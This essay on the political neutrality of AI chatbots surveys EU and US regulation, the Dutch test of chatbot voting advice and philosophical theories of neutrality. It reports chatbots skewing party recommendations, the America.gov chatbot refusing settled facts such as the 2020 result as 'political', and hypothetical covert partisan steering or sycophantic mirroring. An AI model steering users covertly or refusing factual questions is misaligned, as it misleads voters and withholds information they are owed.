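European Union law requires developers to look for risks to elections and public debate, reduce them and document what they did. It does not require models to be politically neutral, and unlike China's national standard, it does not list political answers that a model must not give. Each member state keeps its own idea of fair political coverage. In the United States, a presidential order requires "ideological neutrality", but only of models that the federal government buys. American regulators have also proposed treating hidden political steering of any chatbot as deception.

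### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its introduction names fairness as an ethical principle for AI, but fairness there means avoiding discrimination and biases that other laws already prohibit, rather than balance between parties.

The Act's heaviest duties for language models concern "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU, and report serious incidents. These risks include harm to fundamental rights and to "society as a whole", and the Act's introduction gives harm to democratic processes as an example. A developer could reasonably count a steady slant in answers to millions of voters as such a risk. But the Act provides no measure of slant, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about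 the same answers to the pension question.

A July 2025 Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and "harmful manipulation". Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. This would cover a model that someone could use to run a covert campaign against the pension protesters, but probably not one that merely repeats the ministry's figures to everyone who asks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter that covers these risks, and Meta refused to sign.

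Developers must also publish a summary of their training content, which could help outsiders trace a model's slant. Under the official template, the summary must list the websites that supplied the most text, so a researcher could check it for state news agencies. This check would miss most official text, though, because that text mostly reaches training sets through other websites, as Waight and colleagues found.

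The Act comes closest to regulating political answers in its list of high-risk systems, which includes AI intended to influence elections or how people vote. Providers of these systems must check their data for bias, keep records, allow human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy. But the category depends on what the provider intends, so a general chatbot that names a party when a user asks for one is not clearly covered, especially if the company's terms forbid voting advice. The duties also don't require even-handedness. A party could in principle meet all of them with a chatbot built to win votes for it, as long as the chatbot avoided the manipulative techniques that the Act bans.

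The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states both backed a new date of 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. The Act's transparency duties start earlier, in August 2026. Chatbots must make clear that they are machines unless this is obvious, and publishers must label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless an editor takes responsibility for it. The label does not indicate whether the text is fair.

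### Civic discourse and public broadcasters

The Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines, with extra duties for those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess every year whether their services have negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes", take reasonable steps against them, and pay for an independent audit. The Act doesn't describe good civic discourse. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections are a little more specific about AI. They recommend that AI-generated election information rely on trustworthy sources, such as electoral authorities, and that services warn users about possible errors. This works well for factual questions, such as when polling stations open, but not for political judgments, such as whether a pension law is good, because no authority can supply the correct view.

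Whether the Act covers a chatbot depends largely on where the user finds it. The Act applies to AI features inside a search engine or platform that the Commission has designated as very large. In May 2024 the Commission ordered Microsoft to hand over information about Bing's AI features, partly because false answers could mislead voters. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Grok's use on X, mainly over sexualised fake images. It is less clear how the Act applies to chatbots with their own apps. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold. But the extra duties begin only after the Commission designates a service, and in early 2026 it was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT.

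Only the European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, requires anybody to provide impartial political information. Member states must ensure that public service media offer "a plurality of information and opinions" in an impartial manner. Each state defines its broadcasters' remit, so Germany can keep its supervisory councils and France can keep its regulator's review of a channel's whole schedule. The duty might apply to a chatbot that a public broadcaster ran as part of its service, but it doesn't apply to OpenAI or DeepSeek. A developer that offers one model in all 27 member states therefore doesn't have to follow any of their traditions of fairness in broadcasting.

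### The Dutch test of voting advice

A Dutch case shows how little a national authority can do about a biased chatbot under these laws. About a week before the general election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority published a comparison of four well-known chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online voter guides. *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (Dutch News, 2025) names ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok among the chatbots. The authority gave the chatbots political preferences and recorded which party each put first. Some of the preferences exactly matched one party's positions, so the chatbots' answers could be checked against the correct party.

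According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats, first in more than 56 per cent of cases. For one chatbot the share was above 80 per cent. D66, the VVD and two other parties came first much less often. The Christian democratic CDA and three smaller parties almost never did, even when the preferences exactly matched theirs.

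A test designed for American politics could have missed this bias, because the two leading recommendations were fairly even between left and right. Dutch News reported that the PVV came first in 30 per cent of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in 25 per cent. But the chatbots directed many kinds of voters to the most prominent party on their side, which the authority called polarising. The two parties together later won less than a third of the vote. Comparing the recommendations with that result proves little on its own, because the test inputs were not a sample of Dutch voters, but the mismatches with parties' own positions don't depend on the election result.

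The authority blamed training data that nobody can check and web information that may be wrong or out of date. According to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports elections, the authority called the chatbots clearly but not deliberately biased. A likely explanation, which the test did not examine, is that the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA appear most often in text about the Dutch right and left, so a model that has roughly classified someone's politics tends to name them.

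The authority's standard of neutrality was narrow and fairly easy to defend. It wanted a tool to match users with parties based on the parties' stated positions, using a method outsiders could verify. It insisted that Kieskompas and StemWijzer don't give voting advice, because they only show how close each party is to the user. Chatbots could meet this standard without weighing any party's arguments, but they failed to meet it in the test.

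The authority warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and asked companies to prevent such use, but it imposed no penalty. It also argued that AI systems that give voting advice should meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

By February 2026 the problem had spread to websites built to give voting advice. Before that year's municipal elections, local media reported that AI voting guides in several towns were giving false information and recommending parties that were not standing. Mirjam Bikker, a member of parliament, asked the government what it would do. The interior minister replied on 13 March that no Dutch body had the power to act against an AI voting guide for being unreliable or opaque (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Bikker*, 2026). The law putting the AI Act into effect in the Netherlands was still in preparation. The minister had talked to AI companies,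 partly because of the data protection authority's findings, and was raising the matter with the European Commission. The maker of one guide, keus.nl, which ran on Claude, took it offline.

The minister also explained that the state had never supervised voter guides of any kind because the government has to stay neutral in debates about elections. This is a serious reason for caution, since a ministry that could correct a voter guide could also bias it. But it also prevents the state from enforcing neutrality on others. The minister was considering whether the government should help keep the guides reliable, understandable and transparent, which would not require it to judge which party a guide favoured.

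In April 2026, a research brief described in University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) found similar faults in Denmark, where popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, tended to favour certain parties when asked whom a user should vote for. Denmark has different parties and the researchers ran their own test, so the finding doesn't establish whether the companies had responded to the Dutch warning. If they had, their changes did not prevent the same kind of bias there.

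### "Ideological neutrality" in federal purchasing

The United States government defined neutrality in its rules for buying AI. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving truthful answers to factual questions, putting accuracy and objectivity first, and stating uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" means that models should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and that developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

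Most American editors could accept these principles as written. The reply that uses budget projections meets the first principle, and the two-sided reply meets the second. A refusal probably meets both, since it contains nothing false or partisan.

The order's examples are much less neutral. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma and objects to concepts including "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism" (quoted in a joint submission by three American digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the EFF, 2026). It gives no matching examples of right-wing dogma, so a vendor who wanted to keep a contract would have good reason to check more carefully for left-wing bias than for right-wing bias, much as xAI told its tutors to do.

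In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance giving agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. New contracts for language models must require vendors to comply with the two principles. Vendors must supply basic documents, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses, and give users a way to report bad answers. An agency can also ask how the vendor trained the model, what its system prompt contains and how it scored in tests for bias. Vendors don't have to reveal the model's weights. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for shutting the system down.

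Unlike the Chinese standard, the guidance sets no pass mark and no bank of questions. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore supply much of the evidence from their own tests, and they choose what counts as bias in those tests.

### Undisclosed steering as deception

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed to apply a related idea to AI sold to the public. A second executive order, from December 2025, had required the FTC to explain when state laws that make companies alter "truthful outputs" conflict with the federal ban on deception. According to Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, the order gave the agency 90 days, so the proposal was more than three months late. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that the proposal contrasts accuracy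 with ideology, as the purchasing order does.

Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, sets out the argument. AI companies tell customers, directly or by implication, that their products are meant to give accurate, objective and useful answers, and customers reasonably rely on this. A company misleads them if it deliberately steers the answers towards some other goal without saying so, for example for ideological reasons, under political pressure or to avoid liability under a state law. Honest mistakes that result from the limits of the technology generally don't count. A company can also protect itself with a disclosure prominent enough to change what customers expect.

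The FTC's main example of a harmful state law is Colorado's AI Act, which made companies potentially liable for discriminatory results. In announcing its proposal, the agency wrote that the law "appears to coerce" companies into altering outputs to suit the state's ideology (FTC, 2026). It argued that federal law overrides such laws where they conflict with it.

Critics rejected the idea that a model starts with accurate answers that a company then distorts. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), from another law firm, ZwillGen, calls this a fundamental misunderstanding of how developers build AI. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the EFF add that developers make subjective choices at every stage, so there is no unaltered version to go back to. This objection is convincing for the pension question, where a developer must choose among several defensible replies. It is weaker when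 a company advertises an objective chatbot but secretly instructs it to favour one party, because hiding that instruction could mislead customers even if no perfectly accurate model exists.

In their constitutional argument, the three groups compare chatbots with newspapers. They imagine an agency telling newspapers that readers expect the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or carry a permanent disclaimer. They write that Americans would be outraged by this, and that the same rule for AI is no better. They rely partly on the 1974 Supreme Court ruling against Florida's right of reply in newspapers, and on a 2024 ruling in which the court wrote that government has no business deciding "the right balance of private expression". American courts have not settled how far these rulings protect chatbots. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined,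 at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

The groups also object that the FTC's examples, such as a developer who corrects "historical injustices" or promotes "so-called 'equity'", concern only one side of politics. They warn that a later commission could use the same power against models' answers about vaccines or climate change. They accept that the FTC may pursue specific false statements that cause commercial harm, and that the government may choose what speech it buys for itself. The FTC could meet much of their criticism by limiting its policy to false advertising claims. *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), published by the technology news site *Techdirt*, recalls an earlier case of overreach. In 1978 the agency proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children, and Congress responded by cutting back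 its powers.

The public could comment on the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) until 31 July. At the end of August the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even a final version would have limited force, because a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give, according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026).

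### America.gov and the 2020 election

The federal government soon faced a question about the neutrality of its own chatbot. On 29 September 2026, Trump launched America.gov, a website where a chatbot running on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok uses official government sources to answer questions. Weissert reported in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026) that the chatbot promptly contradicted Trump. It answered that federal sources did not show fraud had changed the result of the 2020 election, that recent global warming comes largely from human emissions, and that the Pentagon is the headquarters of the Department of Defense, which Trump had rebranded the Department of War.

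In the pension example, a chatbot that relies on official sources gives the ministry's side. On America.gov, the same norm led to answers that embarrassed the president, because federal election officials, climate scientists and statisticians had published findings he disliked. A norm of following official sources protects a government less when its agencies can publish inconvenient facts.

The answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When asked again about 2020, the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. The next day it told the news agency AFP that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections". It still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever, according to The Straits Times' *US government's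 new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

The refusals were temporary and affected only some users. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reports getting a refusal on the morning of 30 September, while a colleague in Arkansas got the answer that Biden had won by 306 electoral votes to 232. By the time the article appeared that day, Lotz was getting full answers again.

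Nobody has established the cause of the refusals, although the headline on Weissert's report attributes them to the White House. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that such questions may be close to the limit of what a model treats as too political, so the response could vary by chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle them differently, and the site can reuse stored answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads a foundation for evaluating AI, thought the cause could be chance or guardrails designed to suit the president or the party. Chance alone doesn't easily explain why several subjects became off limits during one event. A new instruction or filter seems more likely, and stored answers could then explain why users saw different responses the next day. If so, it is still unclear who made the change and whether the aim was to protect Trump or to keep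 a service for benefits and passports out of arguments.

Declining to say who won the 2020 election was a poor way to be neutral, whatever the motive. The winner is a matter of record, and a chatbot that labels the question "political commentary" treats a settled fact as an opinion because a powerful person disputes it. The purchasing order covers models that agencies buy, but it does little to prevent such refusals because it only requires truthful answers to factual questions, and a refusal isn't untruthful. Sweden's broadcasting rules avoid this gap by requiring broadcasters to inform the public.

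### What each regulator could detect and punish

The European and American rules would catch different kinds of bias:

| Rule | Whom it covers | What could count against them | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic risk | Developers of the largest models | Failing to assess or reduce a serious risk to society | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
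| AI Act, high risk | Providers of AI intended to influence votes | Poor data checks, records, accuracy or oversight | The same |
| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Failing to assess or reduce risks to elections and public debate | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| US purchasing order | Companies selling language models to federal agencies | Untruthful answers or hidden partisan judgements | Loss of the contract and the cost of shutting the system down |
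| FTC proposal | Companies that market AI | Deliberate steering that customers don't know about | An order to stop, with fines usually only for breaking it |

The EU and US rules differ most on intent. The FTC's theory would hardly apply to the chatbots in the Dutch test, because nobody planned for them to mislead voters. Just before the American midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. The same limit applies to much of this, and to a slant towards Beijing that a model has picked up from Chinese state media. The EU's duties to assess risk can cover such unintended effects if they are serious enough.

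A small, deliberate bias is harder for the EU to punish. If a company secretly told its chatbot to describe one party's pension plans a little more warmly, the effect might be too slight to count as a systemic risk, but it would be a clear case for the FTC. Softening a model's answers about the president to please the White House would also be a clear case, since the proposal's examples include giving in to political pressure. But the FTC may not be eager to bring that case, because its chairman describes the policy as advancing the president's goals. It also couldn't easily act over America.gov, because the law it enforces is aimed at businesses, not government departments.

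Regulators also differ in what they can inspect. The European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and test the model, and the FTC can compel companies to produce records. Either could find a hidden instruction. The Dutch authority tested the chatbots much as any member of the public could, which allowed it to find the bias but not to trace its cause.

### Whether any rule has changed an answer

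There is little evidence that these rules have changed what models tell people. Google's decision to have Gemini decline many election questions is weak evidence of European influence, because the company announced the policy in December 2023 for the American elections, before the Commission issued its guidelines. The Dutch warning led to talks with companies, and keus.nl disappeared after bad publicity rather than an order from a regulator.

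In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias within four months of the purchasing order. The order gave them a reason to, since agencies can ask vendors for such results. But it can explain little of GPT-5's lower bias score, because OpenAI released that model only two weeks after the order. Wilde and colleagues still found a left lean in most of the newer models they tested.

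The rules have a more obvious effect on what companies say about their models than on the models' answers. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) advises companies to check whether their public claims match their models' objectives, and whether their disclosures explain when another objective takes priority over accuracy. A company could follow all of this advice without changing how its models answer.

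America.gov is the only case in which answers visibly changed, and they changed back within about a day. A researcher could test whether the purchasing order affects answers by asking the same political questions of the version of a model that agencies buy and the version the public uses, and repeating them after each new contract. If only the government's version changed, the order would be the likely cause. If both changed, the company might have altered its model for everyone to satisfy the government, or for unrelated reasons.

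## One standard for all, a standard for each country, or a declared viewpoint

A company that offers the same chatbot in Berlin, Singapore and Chicago can obey the law in all three cities and still not know how the chatbot should answer the pension question, because local traditions differ on what a fair answer is. The company could apply one standard everywhere, adapt the answers to each country, or give up on neutrality and declare its model's viewpoint. Defenders of these options disagree partly because they mean different things by "neutral".

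### Neutral aims, effects and treatment

The American philosopher John Rawls thought a just state could be neutral in its aims but not in its effects. A state with neutral aims does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine", as Fisher and colleagues quote him. A comprehensive doctrine is a person's general view of life and of right and wrong. A state with neutral effects would have to leave every such view as popular, or as easy to live by, as it was before. Rawls was writing about governments, but Fisher and colleagues think the same ideas apply to private developers.

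The political philosopher Patten argues in *Liberal Neutrality* that neither version matches what people usually mean by neutrality. Suppose legislators make the majority's religion official because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority, and have no opinion on whether the religion is true. The policy clearly favors one religion, even though their aim is neutral between religions. Lee Kuan Yew's case for restraining the press has the same weakness, since closing a newspaper only to prevent riots still silences the newspaper's side.

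Neutral effects are too much to require, because almost no policy has them. Even basic freedoms make dull and unpopular ways of life harder to sustain, since people are free to leave them. Similarly, an accurate pension projection helps whichever side it supports, so a model with neutral effects would have to hide the projection or offset its effect.

Patten instead proposes neutrality of treatment, giving rivals equal help regardless of how well each then does. For example, a town that opens a field to any team that signs up treats softball and cricket players alike, even if so few residents want cricket that they may never get a game together. Anthropic's test with paired prompts applies this idea by checking whether a model helps both parties equally well. The equal-approval rule of Stray and colleagues is based on an effect, how much each side approves of the answer, so a model could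 pass one test and fail the other.

Joseph Raz, who supplied the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, did not think the state had a duty to be neutral. Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz* that Raz combined liberalism with perfectionism, the view that a state should actively promote the good of its people. Raz defined neutrality narrowly, as helping or hindering rivals to the same degree, and pointed out that such equal treatment is sometimes unfair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), he also argued that valuable ways of life need political support and that many might not survive strict neutrality. The same argument could apply to journalism. A model that treated checked reporting and ministry press releases as equally good sources would be neutral between them but would do nothing to support the reporting,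 which costs more to produce.

### One standard for everyone

Human rights law is the obvious candidate for a worldwide standard, because governments with very different press systems have endorsed at least some of it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 protects the freedom to seek and receive information "regardless of frontiers". In *An Export We Don’t Want*, Suzor, a member of the Oversight Board, applies human rights reasoning to the Board's finding that models are more reluctant to criticise repressive governments. He worries that one country's speech laws could limit what people everywhere can get from a chatbot, which he calls "censorship-by-proxy". He wants companies to look for such effects before they do harm, which they could do without taking a position on policy questions such as pensions.

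Fisher and colleagues also made an exception for human rights in their tests. They wanted models to present several views on ordinary political questions, but to answer directly when a question concerned a right in the Universal Declaration. GPT-4o answered directly on 64.6 per cent of the 48 statements they based on the Declaration's articles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 68.8 per cent and avoided another 16.7 per cent. Both models are now old, but the gap shows that companies had not settled whether human rights were open to debate.

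Human rights law leaves most everyday political questions open. The Declaration includes a right to social security but doesn't specify when a bricklayer may retire. It also allows legal limits on rights to protect public order, which Lee could have cited in his defence. Some governments never fully accepted human rights law. Saudi Arabia abstained when the United Nations adopted the Declaration, and China signed the later treaty on civil and political rights but has not ratified it. Human rights law is therefore more useful as a minimum than as a complete standard. If a company's model would write a protest flyer about a president, human rights law gives the company good reason to let it write one about a king. But it doesn't settle whether the model should set out both sides of the pension dispute or start with the projections.

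Critics say such a standard is liberal neutrality under another name. Thomas Nagel made a similar objection in 1973 to Rawls's thought experiment, which asks what principles people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. Nagel argued that the experiment already assumed an individualistic ideal, in which the best life is the unhindered pursuit of one's own path. Stray and colleagues justify equal approval partly by this thought experiment, so the objection applies to them too. Someone who agrees with Xi that the media should guide the public would reject their method from the start, because it lets the public judge the answers.

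Rawls later conceded part of this in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, where he wrote that public reason, by which citizens argue from reasons that others can share, belongs to a constitutional democracy. He classed doctrines that reject it as unreasonable.

Patten's better reply is that people can have non-neutral reasons for being neutral. The United States, for example, might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway just to keep Sweden's friendship. Patten's own reason is that everyone should have a fair opportunity to direct their own life, which he openly calls a liberal value. On this view, the state owes no neutrality to a view that would deny others this opportunity. *Neutrality, Political* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise suggests that liberals should perhaps admit that their neutrality is superficial compared with the values behind it.

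Answering the charge of incoherence this way means admitting that not everyone shares the standard. A company that adopts it can still be neutral between the ministry and the protesters, but it has sided with liberal editors against Xi.

### Equal approval in two countries

A procedure such as equal approval requires less agreement about values, and it can give different results in different places. Suppose researchers in two invented countries show people two answers to the pension question. One sets out both sides, and the other weighs the evidence. These are the average approval scores, from 0 to 1:

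| Country and answer | Supporters of the law | Opponents of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1, two-sided | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Country 1, evidence-weighing | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Country 2, two-sided | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Country 2, evidence-weighing | 0.65 | 0.62 |

In country 1, both camps prefer the two-sided answer, and in country 2 both prefer the one that weighs the evidence. The rule discards any answer that could be replaced without loss to either side. That leaves only one answer in each country, so there is no need to compare how equal the scores are. A company could apply this rule everywhere and still follow something like the American norm in one country and something closer to the British norm in the other. This largely answers the objection that a worldwide standard imposes one culture's idea of fairness.

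The result depends on who counts as a side, however. Suppose that half of the opponents in country 2 are older manual workers, who object to working longer, and half are young workers, who object to the cost. The scores might then look like this:

| Group in country 2 | Two-sided answer | Evidence-weighing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Older opponents | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Young opponents | 0.45 | 0.84 |

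The two groups of opponents still average 0.60 and 0.62. But if each group counts as a side, the rule can no longer discard the two-sided answer, because the older workers strongly prefer it. The gap between the most and least satisfied groups is 0.30 for the two-sided answer and 0.44 for the other, so the rule now selects the two-sided answer, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Stray and colleagues also consider choosing the answer with the highest score from its least satisfied group, which gives the same result (0.45 against 0.40).

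Their suggestion of choosing sides by size doesn't remove this problem. If supporters make up half the population and two groups of opponents make up a quarter each, the size rule guarantees each opposing group its own place only when an answer has room for four positions. Whoever sets the length of answers may therefore also decide which answer is neutral. Stray and colleagues mention making approval proportional to the size of each side instead, but this would favour the majority.

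The procedure also depends on people giving honest scores. In a country that punishes dissent, people may say they approve of the official account out of fear, just as Chinese journalists may have been careful about what they told researchers. The result would then be the government's norm, but it would look like the public's choice. Researchers could also survey emigrants, but they would first have to decide whether people who have left the country count as a side.

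### A standard for each country

Those who favour local standards start from the fact that people differ in what they want from a model. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that training on human ratings usually aims at an average preference and treats the variation around it as noise. They present evidence that this training may make a model's answers less representative of the range of opinion in a population. They describe three ways in which a model could be pluralistic:

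- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model can faithfully adopt a particular perspective on request, such as that of a culture or a political school.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

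An Overton-pluralistic model would include the young workers' complaint about the pension law along with the better-known arguments. A distributionally pluralistic model would produce answers in favour of the law 60 per cent of the time if 60 per cent of the country favoured it. This is useful for simulating an opinion poll, one of the purposes Sorensen and colleagues have in mind, but it doesn't help someone who asks once and wants to know who is right.

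Local standards mostly depend on steerable pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes fitting models to particular groups and cultures as a popular use of this approach. Researchers usually check such models against opinion surveys, which measure stance. A model could match most Danes' opinions about pensions and still not follow Danish broadcasters' idea of a fair report. To steer a model towards a local norm, a developer would need examples of answers that people there consider fair, including people who disagree about the law.

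A country could also build its own model. Buyl and colleagues think their results may persuade governments to support home-grown models, particularly where little text exists in the local language. Germany's OpenGPT-X project, for example, designed its Teuken model to reflect European values better than English-centred models. Such a model might not have to be large. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed a main model, several community models and another model to summarise their answers.

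The main objection to local standards is that following them would mean accommodating censors. The Chinese government has already written down its standard, and a company that wanted to respect local norms could hardly ignore it. Local standards can also fail minorities. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributionally pluralistic model repeats common opinions most often, even harmful ones, and that steering a model towards a broad group can reduce its members to a stereotype. People abroad may also get the wrong standard. If the model chooses a standard by language, a Thai student in Brisbane who writes in Thai could get answers meant for Thailand.

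Advocates can reply that a government's norms may differ from its people's, as survey answers from Singapore's journalists and Tong's interviews in China suggest. A developer could learn the local norm from such journalists instead of from the regulator. It could also let users choose, so the student in Brisbane could ask for the standard of an Australian broadcaster or a Thai newspaper.

This reply works well for differences between countries such as Germany and the United States, where people can argue openly about what their press should do, but badly in China, where a company that offered users a choice of norms would probably not get its model registered. Sorensen and colleagues would also exclude some perspectives, such as hate speech, though they admit that the selection can be arbitrary. Even a system of local standards therefore needs a common minimum, which its advocates have to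 defend much as others defend human rights.

### A declared viewpoint

Buyl and colleagues regard the differences they found between models as evidence that neutrality is itself a cultural and ideological idea. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who wanted democracies to let opposing views compete openly instead of suppressing their differences. They also warn that governments can easily abuse a legal duty of neutrality because neutrality is poorly defined. The American purchasing order lends some support to this warning, since its examples of dogma all come from the left. Buyl and colleagues recommend that regulators make companies disclose design choices that could affect a model's ideology, and prevent a few models from dominating the market. Customers would then consider a model's outlook as well as its price and accuracy, much as they do when choosing a newspaper.

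Fisher and colleagues also think full neutrality is impossible but want developers to approximate it and be open about the compromises. They propose eight techniques, some for single answers, some for a whole model and one for the whole market:

| Technique | What it would mean for the pension question | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
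| Avoidance | It gives a related fact, such as the current pension age | The fact may confuse the user or sound like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | The answer is long and may make weak claims look strong |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as biased | The answer may still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and similar political topics alike | It can't adapt to a user's circumstances |
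| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's own leaning | It may reinforce that leaning |
| System transparency | The company publishes the model's known biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Different models lean in different directions | Users must know how each one leans |

They assessed each technique for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. Uniform neutrality met four of the five criteria, failing only on user control, and each of the others met three. Reflective neutrality is an odd inclusion, because it means the model agrees with everyone, which most researchers would call sycophantic.

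Fisher and colleagues suggest a "Political Nutrition Label" that shows a model's leanings on several dimensions, such as economic policy, social questions and attitudes to the establishment. It would also describe the training data and the people who rated and tested the model. Companies would publish separate labels for different countries and languages, which makes sense because one model's answers favored Greece in Greek and Turkey in Turkish. The label would be more useful if it also described the model's neutrality norm, for example when the model gives a verdict and when it only lists opinions. Nobody has settled who should write such labels.

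One objection is that few users switch between models. Someone who uses a chatbot mainly for work emails has little reason to ask another about pensions. Competition also helps only if the models differ, and Fisher and colleagues noted in 2025 that most leaned the same way. They also cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when people knew about the bias. This is a more serious problem for disclosure, because it would remain even if everyone read the label.

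Advocates can reply that disclosure can work even if some users don't read the label. A newspaper, school system or government department that chooses a model for many people can compare several, and journalists can check whether a company's label is true. But these checks don't protect someone who uses a single chatbot at home.

Stray and colleagues worry instead that each political camp will trust only its own model. They don't think every AI needs to be neutral, but they consider it a public good to have several models that people on all sides trust. They also note that mediators with open ties to one party sometimes succeed, so a model with a declared viewpoint might still win trust from the other side. Disclosure seems most valuable when added to one of the other two approaches. A company that applies equal approval, for instance, should publish whom it counted as a side.

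### Why disagreement does not make all norms equal

Journalists, governments and philosophers have long disagreed about neutrality, but one norm may still be better than another, because reasonable people can be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a restricted form of state neutrality that allows for this possibility, requiring a state to be neutral only between ideals that reason can't rank.

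The same test lets us rank some neutrality norms. Some fail by their own standards. Xi's rule of treating the positive as the mainstream can't produce the true picture he wanted, and evenly split climate coverage broke the American rule that facts come first. Journalists in nearly all the surveyed countries also tended to accept a duty to warn the public about untrue claims, and a model that repeats a pension forecast without mentioning strong evidence that it is false falls short of that standard.

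Other choices are much harder to rank. An American reporter who leaves the verdict to readers and a British broadcaster who gives the stronger case more weight both have good reasons, and their audiences may be used to different approaches. In such cases, a company can reasonably follow local custom or use a procedure such as equal approval.

Some philosophers object to ranking people's views because they think respecting people means respecting their convictions. Raz argued that people can revise their views in response to reasons, so one can respect them and still tell them they are wrong. On his account, a model that shows a protester a projection contradicting one of the protest's claims treats the protester as someone who can weigh evidence. Martha Nussbaum answers that some beliefs are so central to people's search for meaning that a government that disparages them treats the people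 who hold them as less worthy than others. Few people feel that way about a budget projection, but many do about abortion or religion. On those subjects, a model has more reason to withhold its judgment of the values, though not the facts.
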